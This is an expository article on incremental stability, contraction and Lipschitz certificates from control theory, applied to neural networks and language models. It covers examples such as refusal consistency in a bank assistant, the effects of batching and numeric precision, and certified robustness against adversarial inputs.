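# Incremental stability and contraction as tests of whether a neural network's behaviour stays consistent under perturbation

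## What incremental stability and contraction say

Incremental stability is a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with making machines and processes behave as intended. It is a property of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time, in steps or continuously, often in response to outside input. The sequence of states is called a trajectory. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories approach each other when given the same inputs. Two related properties are contraction, which requires the distance between trajectories to shrink at a fixed rate, and Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a map can increase the distance between any two points.

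A neural network is a dynamical system in several senses. Its internal state changes from layer to layer as it processes one input, and from token to token as it generates text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its weights change from step to step during training. Anyone who claims that a network behaves consistently when a user rewords a question, an adversary tampers with the input or a developer fine-tunes the weights is comparing two runs that differ in their starting state, input, weights or arithmetic. That difference is the perturbation, and incremental stability concerns how it changes as the runs proceed.

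### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If a system is run twice from slightly different states, there are three separate claims one might make about the runs. The first is that each run stays bounded, meaning that it never leaves some finite region. The second is that each run returns to an equilibrium, a state at which the system rests. The third is that the two runs approach each other. A stable linear system with no external input satisfies all three claims, which is probably why people treat them as interchangeable, but a nonlinear system can satisfy some of them without the others.

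Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, give an example of a system whose runs approach each other while growing without limit. Its state x changes at the rate t − x, where t is time. Subtracting one run from another cancels the t, so the difference decays like e^(−t). Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that either run behaves sensibly.

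Their counterexample in the other direction is a system in the plane whose runs all spiral in towards one bounded trajectory, turning faster the further out they are. By their formula, two runs that start 100 and 100.05 units from that trajectory, in the same direction, are on opposite sides of it half a time unit later, about 121 units apart. Pairs that start further out can have a smaller initial gap and a larger later one, without limit, so no bound based on the initial gap alone can hold.

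Rüffer and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide on a closed and bounded region that trajectories cannot leave. If one bounded trajectory in such a region uniformly attracts all the others, any two trajectories also converge in the sense of incremental stability. However, the theorem concerns eventual behaviour. The spiral is incrementally stable when confined to such a region, because starting points can no longer be arbitrarily far out, but a small gap between trajectories may still widen a long way before it closes. Contraction gives a numerical bound on how far apart two runs can get.

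### Lipschitz constant, contraction and input-to-state stability

The Lipschitz constant of a map F is the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of inputs x and y. The bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring length. A Lipschitz constant of 3 means that F at most triples the difference between two inputs. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives an equivalent definition for differentiable maps, as the supremum of the norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives, and it describes how F stretches very small differences at one point. The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm, so a quoted value is incomplete unless the norm is given.

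A map from a space to itself is a contraction if its Lipschitz constant q, called the contraction factor, is below 1. Each step then leaves the distance between any two trajectories at most q times what it was, so after k steps it is at most q^k times the initial distance. This bound halves about every 7 steps when q = 0.9 and about every 69 steps when q = 0.99. By Stefan Banach's contraction theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, a state the map leaves unchanged, and every trajectory converges to it.

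So far the two runs have shared their inputs. Incremental input-to-state stability covers the case where they do not. Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, write it for discrete time as a bound with two terms:

distance at step t ≤ β(initial distance, t) + γ(largest input difference so far)

The decay term β grows with the initial distance and falls to zero as t increases. The input term γ is zero when the inputs agree and grows with their difference. Pfrommer and colleagues perturb the input of one run and use the other as a reference, whereas the standard definition lets both inputs vary.

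Incremental stability compares two runs with each other, whereas ordinary input-to-state stability compares one run with a fixed equilibrium. Pfrommer and colleagues use a small example to show that the ordinary kind can tell us little about how two runs differ. Their map shrinks every state in the plane towards the origin while rotating it, one way in the right half-plane and the other way in the left. Every run settles at the origin at an exponential rate, with good tolerance of input noise. But two runs that start on either side of the dividing line can set off in opposite directions and follow quite different paths before they meet again. The shared endpoint therefore gives little assurance when the whole path matters, as it does for a robot or a written answer.

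### The two basic bounds

Contraction gives both terms of the bound explicitly. Let the system be x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), where u is the input. Suppose that F contracts in the state with factor q for every input, and that changing the input changes the output of F by at most c times as much. For two runs with states x and y and inputs u and v, let d(k) be the distance between the states at step k, and let δ be the largest difference between the inputs at any step.

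To get from one step to the next, insert the intermediate term F(y(k), u(k)), which has the second run's state and the first run's input. The triangle inequality gives

d(k+1) ≤ ‖F(x(k), u(k)) − F(y(k), u(k))‖ + ‖F(y(k), u(k)) − F(y(k), v(k))‖ ≤ q·d(k) + c·δ.

The old gap shrinks by q and the inputs add at most c·δ. Apply the inequality to itself: after two steps the distance is at most q²·d(0) + c·δ·(1 + q), after three at most q³·d(0) + c·δ·(1 + q + q²). The sum in brackets is a geometric series and never exceeds 1/(1 − q). Hence, for every k,

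d(k) ≤ q^k·d(0) + c·δ/(1 − q).

The effect of the starting state dies out, and the effect of any lasting difference in the inputs stays bounded. If the inputs differ at a single step, the effect of that difference also decays, by the factor q at every later step. If rounding adds a difference of at most r between the two runs at each step, r replaces c·δ. The recursion also holds when q is above 1, but the bound then grows with k. At q = 1.05, an initial difference can grow by a factor of up to 132 over a hundred steps.

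Continuous-time systems have a contraction rate λ instead of a factor, and λ is computed from the matrix measure of the Jacobian rather than its norm. Davydov and Bullo give the corresponding bound, in which e^(−λt) multiplies the initial distance and the input term approaches ℓ/λ times the largest input difference, with λ in place of 1 − q. Here ℓ is the sensitivity to the input.

A different calculation applies when the map itself changes, as it does when someone edits or retrains the weights. Let F contract with factor q and have the fixed point x*. Let G be another map, within e of F at every state, with a fixed point y*. Since each map leaves its own fixed point in place,

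‖x* − y*‖ = ‖F(x*) − G(y*)‖ ≤ ‖F(x*) − F(y*)‖ + ‖F(y*) − G(y*)‖ ≤ q·‖x* − y*‖ + e.

Moving the term with q to the left and dividing shows that the fixed point shifts by at most e/(1 − q). G need not be a contraction, but it must have a fixed point and lie close to F. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, states the continuous-time counterpart, in which the equilibrium moves by at most ℓ/λ times the change in a parameter.

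Both bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − q), which grows quickly as q approaches 1. It is 5 at q = 0.8, 100 at q = 0.99, and 1,000 at q = 0.999. Without a figure for q, a proof that a system contracts therefore gives almost no information about how far a persistent perturbation can push it.

### One map that contracts and one that does not

Many neural networks use the function tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. Its slope is largest at zero, where the slope is 1. A single artificial neuron that feeds its output back to itself can be written as x(k+1) = 0.8·tanh(x(k)) + u. The slope of this map never exceeds 0.8, so it contracts with factor 0.8. Its sensitivity to the input u is c = 1, so a lasting input difference is amplified at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times.

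With u = 0, runs that start at +1 and −1 are about 0.13 apart after ten steps, within the bound of 0.21. Raising u from 0 to 0.01 moves the fixed point by 0.0498, almost the full fivefold amplification. Raising u to 0.1 moves it by 0.41, and raising u to 1 moves it by only 1.75, because tanh flattens away from zero. The constant 5 is the amplification at the most sensitive place in the state space, and the amplification is smaller elsewhere. The bound for a change of weight is also loose away from zero. Changing the weight from 0.8 to 0.82 changes the map's output by at most 0.02, so the fixed point can shift by at most 0.1. At u = 0.5 it shifts by 0.022, from 1.156 to 1.178.

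If the weight is raised to 1.2 and u is set to zero, the slope at zero is 1.2 and the proof of contraction fails. The map x(k+1) = 1.2·tanh(x(k)) has stable fixed points near +0.79 and −0.79, with an unstable one at zero between them. The distance between a run started at +0.01 and another started at −0.01 grows by about a fifth at each of the first ten steps, to 0.12, and ends at about 1.58, some 79 times the initial 0.02. Every run of this system is bounded and settles at a fixed point, so an engineer who watched only one run would not see this divergence.

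Lasting inputs can do something similar. If a run is resting at −0.79 and a constant input of 0.06 is switched on, the lower fixed point disappears, because it exists only for inputs below about 0.056, and the run climbs to roughly +0.95. The change in the state is almost 29 times the change in the input. An input of 0.05 would have left the state on the negative side. Because the response depends so strongly on whether the input crosses the threshold, no single amplification constant is useful for the system as a whole.

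The same map contracts in parts of its range. A run that starts at 0.5 or above stays there, and the slope in that region is at most 0.944, so any two such runs move closer together. Contraction often holds only within a region, so a claim that relies on it must also show that trajectories stay in that region.

### Lyapunov exponents

When no proof of contraction is available, one can measure a trajectory's Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which very close neighbours separate from it (positive) or approach it (negative). To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the factor by which a tiny difference grows or shrinks at each step and averages over the run. If a system contracts with factor q, no exponent can exceed ln q, which is about −0.22 for 0.8·tanh(x).

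The converse fails, as the 1.2 map shows. The run that starts at +0.01 ends at a fixed point where the slope is 0.68, so its long-run exponent is ln 0.68, or about −0.39. The run from −0.01 has the same exponent, yet the two runs end 1.58 apart. The exponent measures how infinitesimal differences around one trajectory grow or shrink, and averaging over the long run washes out the early steps, when these runs separated. Over the first ten steps alone, the rate is +0.18 per step.

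Analysing a neural network requires a finite-time exponent of that sort anyway. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a language model's forward pass runs for between 6 and about 100 layers, so concepts defined by an infinite limit must be replaced by finite-time versions. A result should then include the number of steps and the starting points, because a finite-time exponent can change sign with either.

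### From infinitesimal differences to finite ones

Most practical tests for contraction examine the Jacobian, which describes infinitesimal differences, while the claims people want to make are about finite ones. The connection runs along a path. Join two states x and y by a straight segment and cut it into tiny pieces. The map stretches each piece by at most the norm of the Jacobian at that spot. If this norm is at most q everywhere on the segment, the map turns the segment into a curve no longer than q times its length. The distance between F(x) and F(y) cannot exceed the length of a curve that joins them, so it is at most q·‖x − y‖. In symbols, with J for the Jacobian,

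F(x) − F(y) = ∫₀¹ J(y + s(x − y))·(x − y) ds.

At the next step the path is already bent, but its length shrinks by q again, and so on.

The bound on the Jacobian has to hold along the whole path, including at states neither run visits. Near +0.79 and −0.79, the 1.2 map has slope 0.68 and shrinks small differences, but any path from one to the other crosses zero, where the slope is 1.2. This is why checking the Jacobian at sampled data points, however many, is not a proof.

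Checking the Jacobian's eigenvalues, which determine the stability of a linear system, is also not enough. Kuang and Lin (2026) recall in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* that a continuous-time system can have a Jacobian with stable eigenvalues at every state and still not be stable in any sense. The Jacobian changes as the state moves, and a sequence of different matrices can produce growth even if each is stable alone. A norm bound avoids this problem because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

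A map can contract in one norm but not in the ordinary Euclidean norm, so testing only the ordinary norm may miss the contraction. For example, the linear map that sends (a, b) to (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, and all its runs converge to zero. But a difference of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after one step, which roughly doubles its ordinary length, and the map's Lipschitz constant in that norm is 2.12. If we instead weight the second coordinate ten times as heavily, measuring length as the square root of a² + (10b)², the same map contracts with factor 0.61. Because b feeds into a, giving b more weight accounts in advance for the growth it later causes in a.

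The choice of metric is legitimate because distances in the two norms differ by a factor between 1 and 10. Converting back to ordinary length introduces the factor of 10 and gives the bound d(k) ≤ 10 × 0.61^k × d(0), which permits growth at first but guarantees decay later. For the start (0, 1), the actual lengths over the first five steps are 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63. A report of a contraction factor should therefore also give the conversion factor, particularly for a system that runs for a few dozen steps, where the decay may not have time to outweigh it.

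The metric can also vary from place to place, so that a step of a given size counts for more in some regions than in others. The path argument still works if lengths are measured in the local metric. Davydov and Bullo cite a theorem that any system with a locally exponentially stable equilibrium contracts in some metric of this kind throughout the equilibrium's region of attraction. Showing only that such a metric exists is therefore little evidence of consistent behaviour, and the strength of a contraction result depends on its particular metric, region and rate.

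### Where the ideas come from

Banach proved the theorem on contracting maps in 1922. Several people independently found the same results on its use for differential equations. Jouffroy's *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* traces these results back through the American mathematician D. C. Lewis, who in 1949 gave a condition on derivatives under which any two solutions approach each other. Lewis measured the length of an arc joining the two solutions, as in the path argument above. George Seifert in 1958 and Zdzisław Opial in 1960 published closely related results, apparently unaware of Lewis's work, and Seifert later printed a note acknowledging Lewis's priority. Jouffroy judges that most of contraction analysis was already available in Lewis's 1949 paper.

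A separate line of work began in the Soviet Union. According to Pavlov and van de Wouw (2017), in *Convergent Systems*, the Russian literature of the 1950s called a periodically driven system "convergent" if it had a single periodic solution that attracted all others. B. P. Demidovich, who published *Dissipativity of a system of nonlinear differential equations in the large* in 1961, extended the notion to systems with any dependence on time and gave a simple test. The test is whether one fixed positive definite matrix P, in effect a weighting of the coordinates like the factor of ten above, makes PJ + JᵀP negative definite, by a uniform margin, for every state and input. If it does, the weighted distance between any two solutions decays exponentially.

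The modern literature starts with Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, who in 1998 introduced the term "contraction analysis" and allowed the metric to depend on state and time. They focused on infinitesimal differences between neighbouring trajectories, which obey a linear equation along each trajectory and can therefore be analysed with linear methods. In 2002 David Angeli started from input-to-state stability and wrote definitions of incremental stability with a decay term and an input term. His definitions fix the measure of distance in advance, so, as Rüffer and colleagues note, a system can satisfy them in one set of coordinates and fail them in another.

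Davydov and Bullo list eight names under which authors have published essentially the same condition for continuous-time systems, including "one-sided Lipschitz", "dissipative Lipschitz", "QUAD" and "incremental quadratically stable". Anyone searching for a result about a particular architecture may have to try more than one name.

### Why the ideas reached neural networks

Some neural networks are dynamical systems by design. A recurrent network feeds its state back to itself as it reads a sequence, and a neural ordinary differential equation replaces the stack of layers with a flow in continuous time. Kuang and Lin write that such flows, when trained without constraints, can have diverging trajectories and react strongly to small perturbations, and they prefer to build stability into the model rather than check for it afterwards. Another motive was robustness to adversarial examples, which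 are inputs altered very slightly to change a network's answer. These succeed because the network amplifies a small difference, and Davydov and Bullo cite work in which enforcing contraction made recurrent, implicit and continuous-depth networks more resistant to them. Control engineers wanted to put learned components inside feedback loops, and Bullo and colleagues describe ways of parameterising a network so that ordinary training can only produce a stable one. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, were not designed with these ideas in mind, but each layer adds an update to a running state, which Farid notes has the form of one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. This resemblance lets us ask the theory's questions about a language model, though Farid warns that in text generation the state is the whole context so far, which grows with every token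 and never returns to an earlier value.

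## Choosing the state, the perturbation and the distance

Suppose a bank's chat assistant must decline any request for another customer's account details, however the user words it, however long the conversation has run, and even after the developer has updated the model. If the vendor tells the bank that the assistant is "stable under perturbation", the bank cannot check this claim until the vendor specifies which index serves as time, what differs between the two runs being compared, how to measure the gap between them, and for which inputs and how many steps the claim should hold.

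### Layers, tokens or training steps

Farid writes a language model as three maps, each with its own state.

- Over layers, the state x holds one hidden vector per token, and layer k adds an update: x(k+1) = x(k) + f_k(x(k)).
- Over generated tokens, the state s is the text so far. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, draws a token y and appends it: s(n+1) = (s(n), y).
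- Over training steps, the state θ is the weights, and the optimiser moves them against the gradient of the loss L on a batch of data: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t)·∇L(θ(t)), where η is the learning rate.

The maps are nested. Generating each token requires a full pass through the layers, and training sets the weights that the other two maps use.

Contraction is undesirable over some indices. Over layers, the starting state is the prompt, and contraction erases it. At a factor of 0.8 per layer, 32 layers would shrink the difference between any two prompts of equal length to less than a thousandth of its size. Unless a later step magnified that difference again, the assistant would answer every prompt in much the same way. Over training steps, the starting state is the weights before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning contracted, a model that had learned to decline the bank's forbidden request and one that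 had not would end up with nearly the same weights after enough steps on the same data, whereas the bank wants the old behaviour to survive the new data.

A model's context only grows as it generates tokens, so two contexts that differ in one token will always differ at that position. Incremental stability therefore cannot hold under any distance that gives old tokens their full weight. Two runs can approach each other only in some summary of the context, such as the last few tokens or the probabilities for the next one.

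Besides the small number of layers, Farid notes two obstacles to applying theorems unchanged. Each layer has its own weights, so a factor measured at one layer need not hold at the next. The learning rate follows a schedule and the statistics of the data can drift, so the map changes during training. For an assistant that holds conversations or uses tools, one can also count interaction steps, with the user's messages as inputs.

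### What differs between the runs

The easiest perturbation to analyse mathematically is a small random vector added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, perturbed embeddings rather than text because this let them control the size of the change. Users can't type such a change, because replacing a word moves its embedding by a jump. Two wordings of the same request may also differ in length and share hardly any words, so there is no position-by-position difference to use in a bound.

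When the perturbation is a long conversation, the earlier context differs but the final request stays the same. The difference can run to thousands of tokens, so a bound proportional to its size may allow almost any reply. When the perturbation is an update to the weights, the map itself changes at every layer and every token. The relevant bound is then the one for a lasting disturbance, with its factor of 1/(1 − q), rather than the one for the decay of an initial difference.

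Two runs can differ even when the text and the weights are identical. Computers round as they add, so the order of a sum affects its last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token predictions from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with inputs run singly and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 predictions. Repeating the unbatched run changed none, so batching caused the differences. All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions where the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, was below 0.05.

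The size of this effect depends on details that few people would think to report. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, batches of 16 altered the margin in about 54% of predictions on sequences of 384 tokens and in none on sequences of 512. A bigger batch is not always a bigger perturbation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's reply to one prompt changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of 8 but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128.

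If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, the random draws are one more input, and we have to specify in the claim whether the two runs share them.

### What each distance leaves out

Jaca and colleagues note that hidden states have no canonical distance, and use several. Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, depends only on direction, so it is zero between a vector and its double. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a score computed from the movement of hidden states helped predict whether a reasoning model's answer was correct. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the score a much weaker predictor on the Qwen3 models, but the cosine version did as well or better on some models not built for reasoning.

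Neither distance shows whether a difference will change the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the token with the highest logit. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. The Euclidean gap between hidden states was about the same whether the outputs diverged or agreed, but the median margin was about 0.00001 where they diverged and 5.9 at comparable steps in runs that agreed. The top token changes exactly when some competitor gains more on the leader than it was behind, so the same disturbance can change the token at one step and not at another. Hidden states can also differ while the text stays identical. Jaca and colleagues found that a perturbation could persist in the hidden states for many tokens before the wording changed.

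Distances between output distributions are closer to behaviour. For two next-token distributions p and q, total variation (TV) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)| and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, recommend it as an interpretable measure because a bound on it also limits the change in a fixed evaluation metric. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if p can produce a token that q cannot, as happens when one server samples from the top 30 tokens and the other from the top 20. Its advantage is that the divergence between whole replies is the sum of the expected per-token divergences.

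Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence. If every token contributes a KL divergence of 0.02, the total variation at each token is at most 0.1. Over a reply of 200 tokens, the KL divergence adds up to 4 and the bound is about 1.4, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the inequality is also loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens.

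A small distance between distributions can still hide an important change. If two tokens have probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 and the values swap, the total variation is only 0.002, but a model that always takes the top token produces a different one. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports top-token agreement and task accuracy separately from mean KL divergence, because a small mean KL divergence doesn't guarantee that either is preserved. A small distance can also allow a large relative increase in a rare event. If the assistant discloses account details in 0.1% of replies, a total variation of 0.01 between whole replies allows that rate to rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

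Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, so it doesn't measure whether two texts mean the same thing. One short insertion turns "I can share those details" into "I cannot share those details", while two refusals may share few words. When Du and colleagues gave programming problems to Qwen2.5-3B, the two number formats produced identical token sequences on 26.2% of the problems, but the resulting programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%.

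The bank cares most about whether a label such as "declined" changes. The method of assigning the label can create or remove apparent instability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma-2 the same science questions using 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they scored it by the likelihood of each answer option, and 0.005 when a second language model judged the answers.

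A judge model is itself sensitive to changes in its input, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that this sensitivity should be measured rather than assumed to be absent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict on several of ten questions.

### Switching norms

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 coordinates. A change of size e in every coordinate has length e in the maximum norm, which records only the largest coordinate. Its Euclidean length is √3072·e, or about 55e. In n dimensions,

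‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √n·‖x‖∞.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and a certificate covers every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The certificate covers a change of 0.5 in a single coordinate, but if all coordinates may change at once, it guarantees safety only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009 per coordinate, roughly two of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Two certificates with the same radius in different norms can therefore offer very different protection.

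Reweighting the coordinates, which revealed the contraction in the earlier linear example, does not work in every norm. Kuang and Lin prove that if a linear system in the plane spirals towards zero and rotates faster than it decays, the maximum norm and the sum of absolute values both grow at some states, however the coordinates are weighted. A system with eigenvalues −1 ± 2i is an example, although it contracts in a suitably weighted Euclidean norm. The other two norms are tempting because they take less computation.

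*Backstepping design for incremental stability* (Zamani and Tabuada, 2010) makes incremental stability independent of the choice of coordinates by requiring only that trajectories approach each other in some metric. Anyone using this definition still needs to report the metric and its conversion factor.

### All inputs, nearby inputs or most inputs

*A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012) defines incremental stability on a chosen set of states that trajectories cannot leave. The claim is global if that set is the whole space and local otherwise. A certificate for an image is narrower still, covering only a ball around that one input. Most tests of language models support claims only about the average over a sample of prompts.

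Average accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. Du and colleagues found that switching number formats changed Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 100 maths problems from 27% to 28%, but 19 answers switched between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions. The standard deviation in accuracy was tiny, but for 14% of these questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

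Refusals show the same pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B refused most often, in 92.5% of replies, but its labels changed on 27.7% of requests. Gemma 3 12B refused in only 78.5% of replies and its labels changed on 18.4% of requests, so the model that refused most often was not the most consistent. Part of the measured inconsistency comes from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a changed label was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with another.

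An intervention can also improve the average without improving the worst case. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned models to widen their margins, which cut batch-induced token changes by 35%, but the remaining changes occurred at margins as large as before.

The number of steps matters just as much. In their test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99.8% of single predictions kept the same top token. If the changes were independent, a 300-token reply would have a 57% chance of containing none.

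### The bank's claim, written twice

The vendor could make either of the following claims about the assistant.

| Choice | Options | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time index | Layers, generated tokens, training steps, interaction steps | Layers, in one forward pass | Generated tokens |
| Perturbation | Embedding, tokens, earlier context, weights, arithmetic, random draws | Wording of the request | Wording, 50 earlier turns of conversation and updated weights |
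| Distance | Norm or cosine on hidden states, total variation or KL divergence, edit distance, label | Total variation for the first token of the reply | Whether the reply declines the request |
| Scope | All inputs, a region, an average | Average over 1,000 wordings | Each of the same 1,000 wordings |
| Steps | Any stated number | One token | The whole reply |

Under claim A, the assistant's replies differ from its reply to a reference wording by an average total variation of at most 0.02, while under claim B it declines every time.

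Claim A can hold while claim B fails. Suppose the total variation is 0.01 for 990 wordings and 0.9 for the other ten, on which the assistant starts to comply. The average is 0.0189, within the limit, but anyone who finds one of the ten wordings gets the account details. Even if every wording met the limit, claim A would not cover the long conversation or the update.

Claim B can also hold while claim A fails. The assistant might decline every time but open with "Sorry" for some wordings and "Unfortunately" for others. The total variation for the first token would then be close to 1 for many wordings, although the difference would not matter to the bank.

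Claim B would also be true of an assistant that declined every request, including a customer's request for their own balance. The bank therefore also needs a claim about requests the assistant should accept. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a relevant test that checks whether a model accepts one harmless phrasing but rejects a near-equivalent.

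## Certifying one forward pass with a Lipschitz bound

The best-developed guarantee of consistency covers a single forward pass of a network with fixed weights, run on two slightly different inputs. It came out of research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues found such inputs by solving a minimisation problem and used them to evade classifiers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and calculated very large upper bounds on how much the layers could amplify a small change. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Many defences that worked against known attacks later failed against stronger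 ones. A certificate instead proves that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction, whatever attack produces it.

### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Let M be the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to scores, with both measured in the p-norm (p = 2 is the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ the maximum norm). An input change δ then moves the vector of scores by at most L·‖δ‖. A movement of a given length can change the difference between two scores by at most 2^(1/q) times that length, where q is conjugate to p, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The prediction therefore cannot change while

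‖δ‖ < M / (L·2^(1/q)).

In the Euclidean norm the factor is √2, because the shortest way to close the gap is for the top score to fall by M/2 and the other score to rise by M/2, a movement of length M/√2. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because both scores can move by the full amount at once. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews both this result for general norms and the methods of estimating L.

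If M = 0.5 and L = 1 in the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Researchers usually test image classifiers at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, so this prediction has a certificate at the two smaller radii but not at the largest. If the same margin comes from a network of ten layers, each of which can at most double a difference, and nothing more is known about L, the only available bound on L is 2^10 = 1,024. The certified radius then falls to about 0.00035, which is about 400 times smaller than the smallest test radius.

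Even a large margin certifies nothing without a value for L. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that multiplying every score by ten also multiplies M and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

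The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. True robust accuracy at ε lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack, which may miss the worst case. A wide gap between the two can mean that the network is fragile in ways no attack has found, or that the bound on L is loose.

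### Finding a value for L

Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so every practical method gives an upper bound. The method that needs the least computation multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value of W, known as the spectral norm. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

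Small errors compound in such a product. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, where some earlier work used 1. The larger value still gives a valid bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it makes that bound 4^10, or about a million, times larger. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, has a bound of 1 plus the layer's constant, so a stack of residual blocks has a bound above 1 even when every layer inside them shrinks differences.

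The product is loose because it assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction the previous layer stretched. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. It does not account for the two neurons pushing the output in opposite directions as x changes.

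LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes such relations into account. It compares two runs of the network, as incremental stability does. Write Δx and Δy for the differences in input and output, Δv_i for the difference in what enters neuron i, and Δz_i for the difference in what leaves it. If the activation's slope is always between 0 and 1, then Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) is never negative. Choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron and check whether

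L²·‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − 2·Σ λ_i·Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δz. If so, the first two terms must together be at least as large as a sum that is never negative, and L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. For the absolute-value network, setting L = 1 and both weights to 1 turns the left side into (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never negative, so the method recovers the exact answer.

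The drawback of this program is its size, since it involves every neuron in the network at once. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that the computation required for their own program of this kind grows with the cube of the number of neurons. They also note that an early version of LipSDP allowed a more general matrix in place of the separate weights λ_i, and that later researchers found counterexamples to that version.

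*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the single large program with a sequence of small ones, each about the size of one layer's weight matrix. A faster variant has a closed-form solution at each layer, so it needs no solver. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while the closed-form variant's bounds are usually looser. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach to local bounds, which hold only within a chosen region of inputs. A local bound can be smaller because many activations are flat over a small region, but it can certify only changes that stay inside that region.

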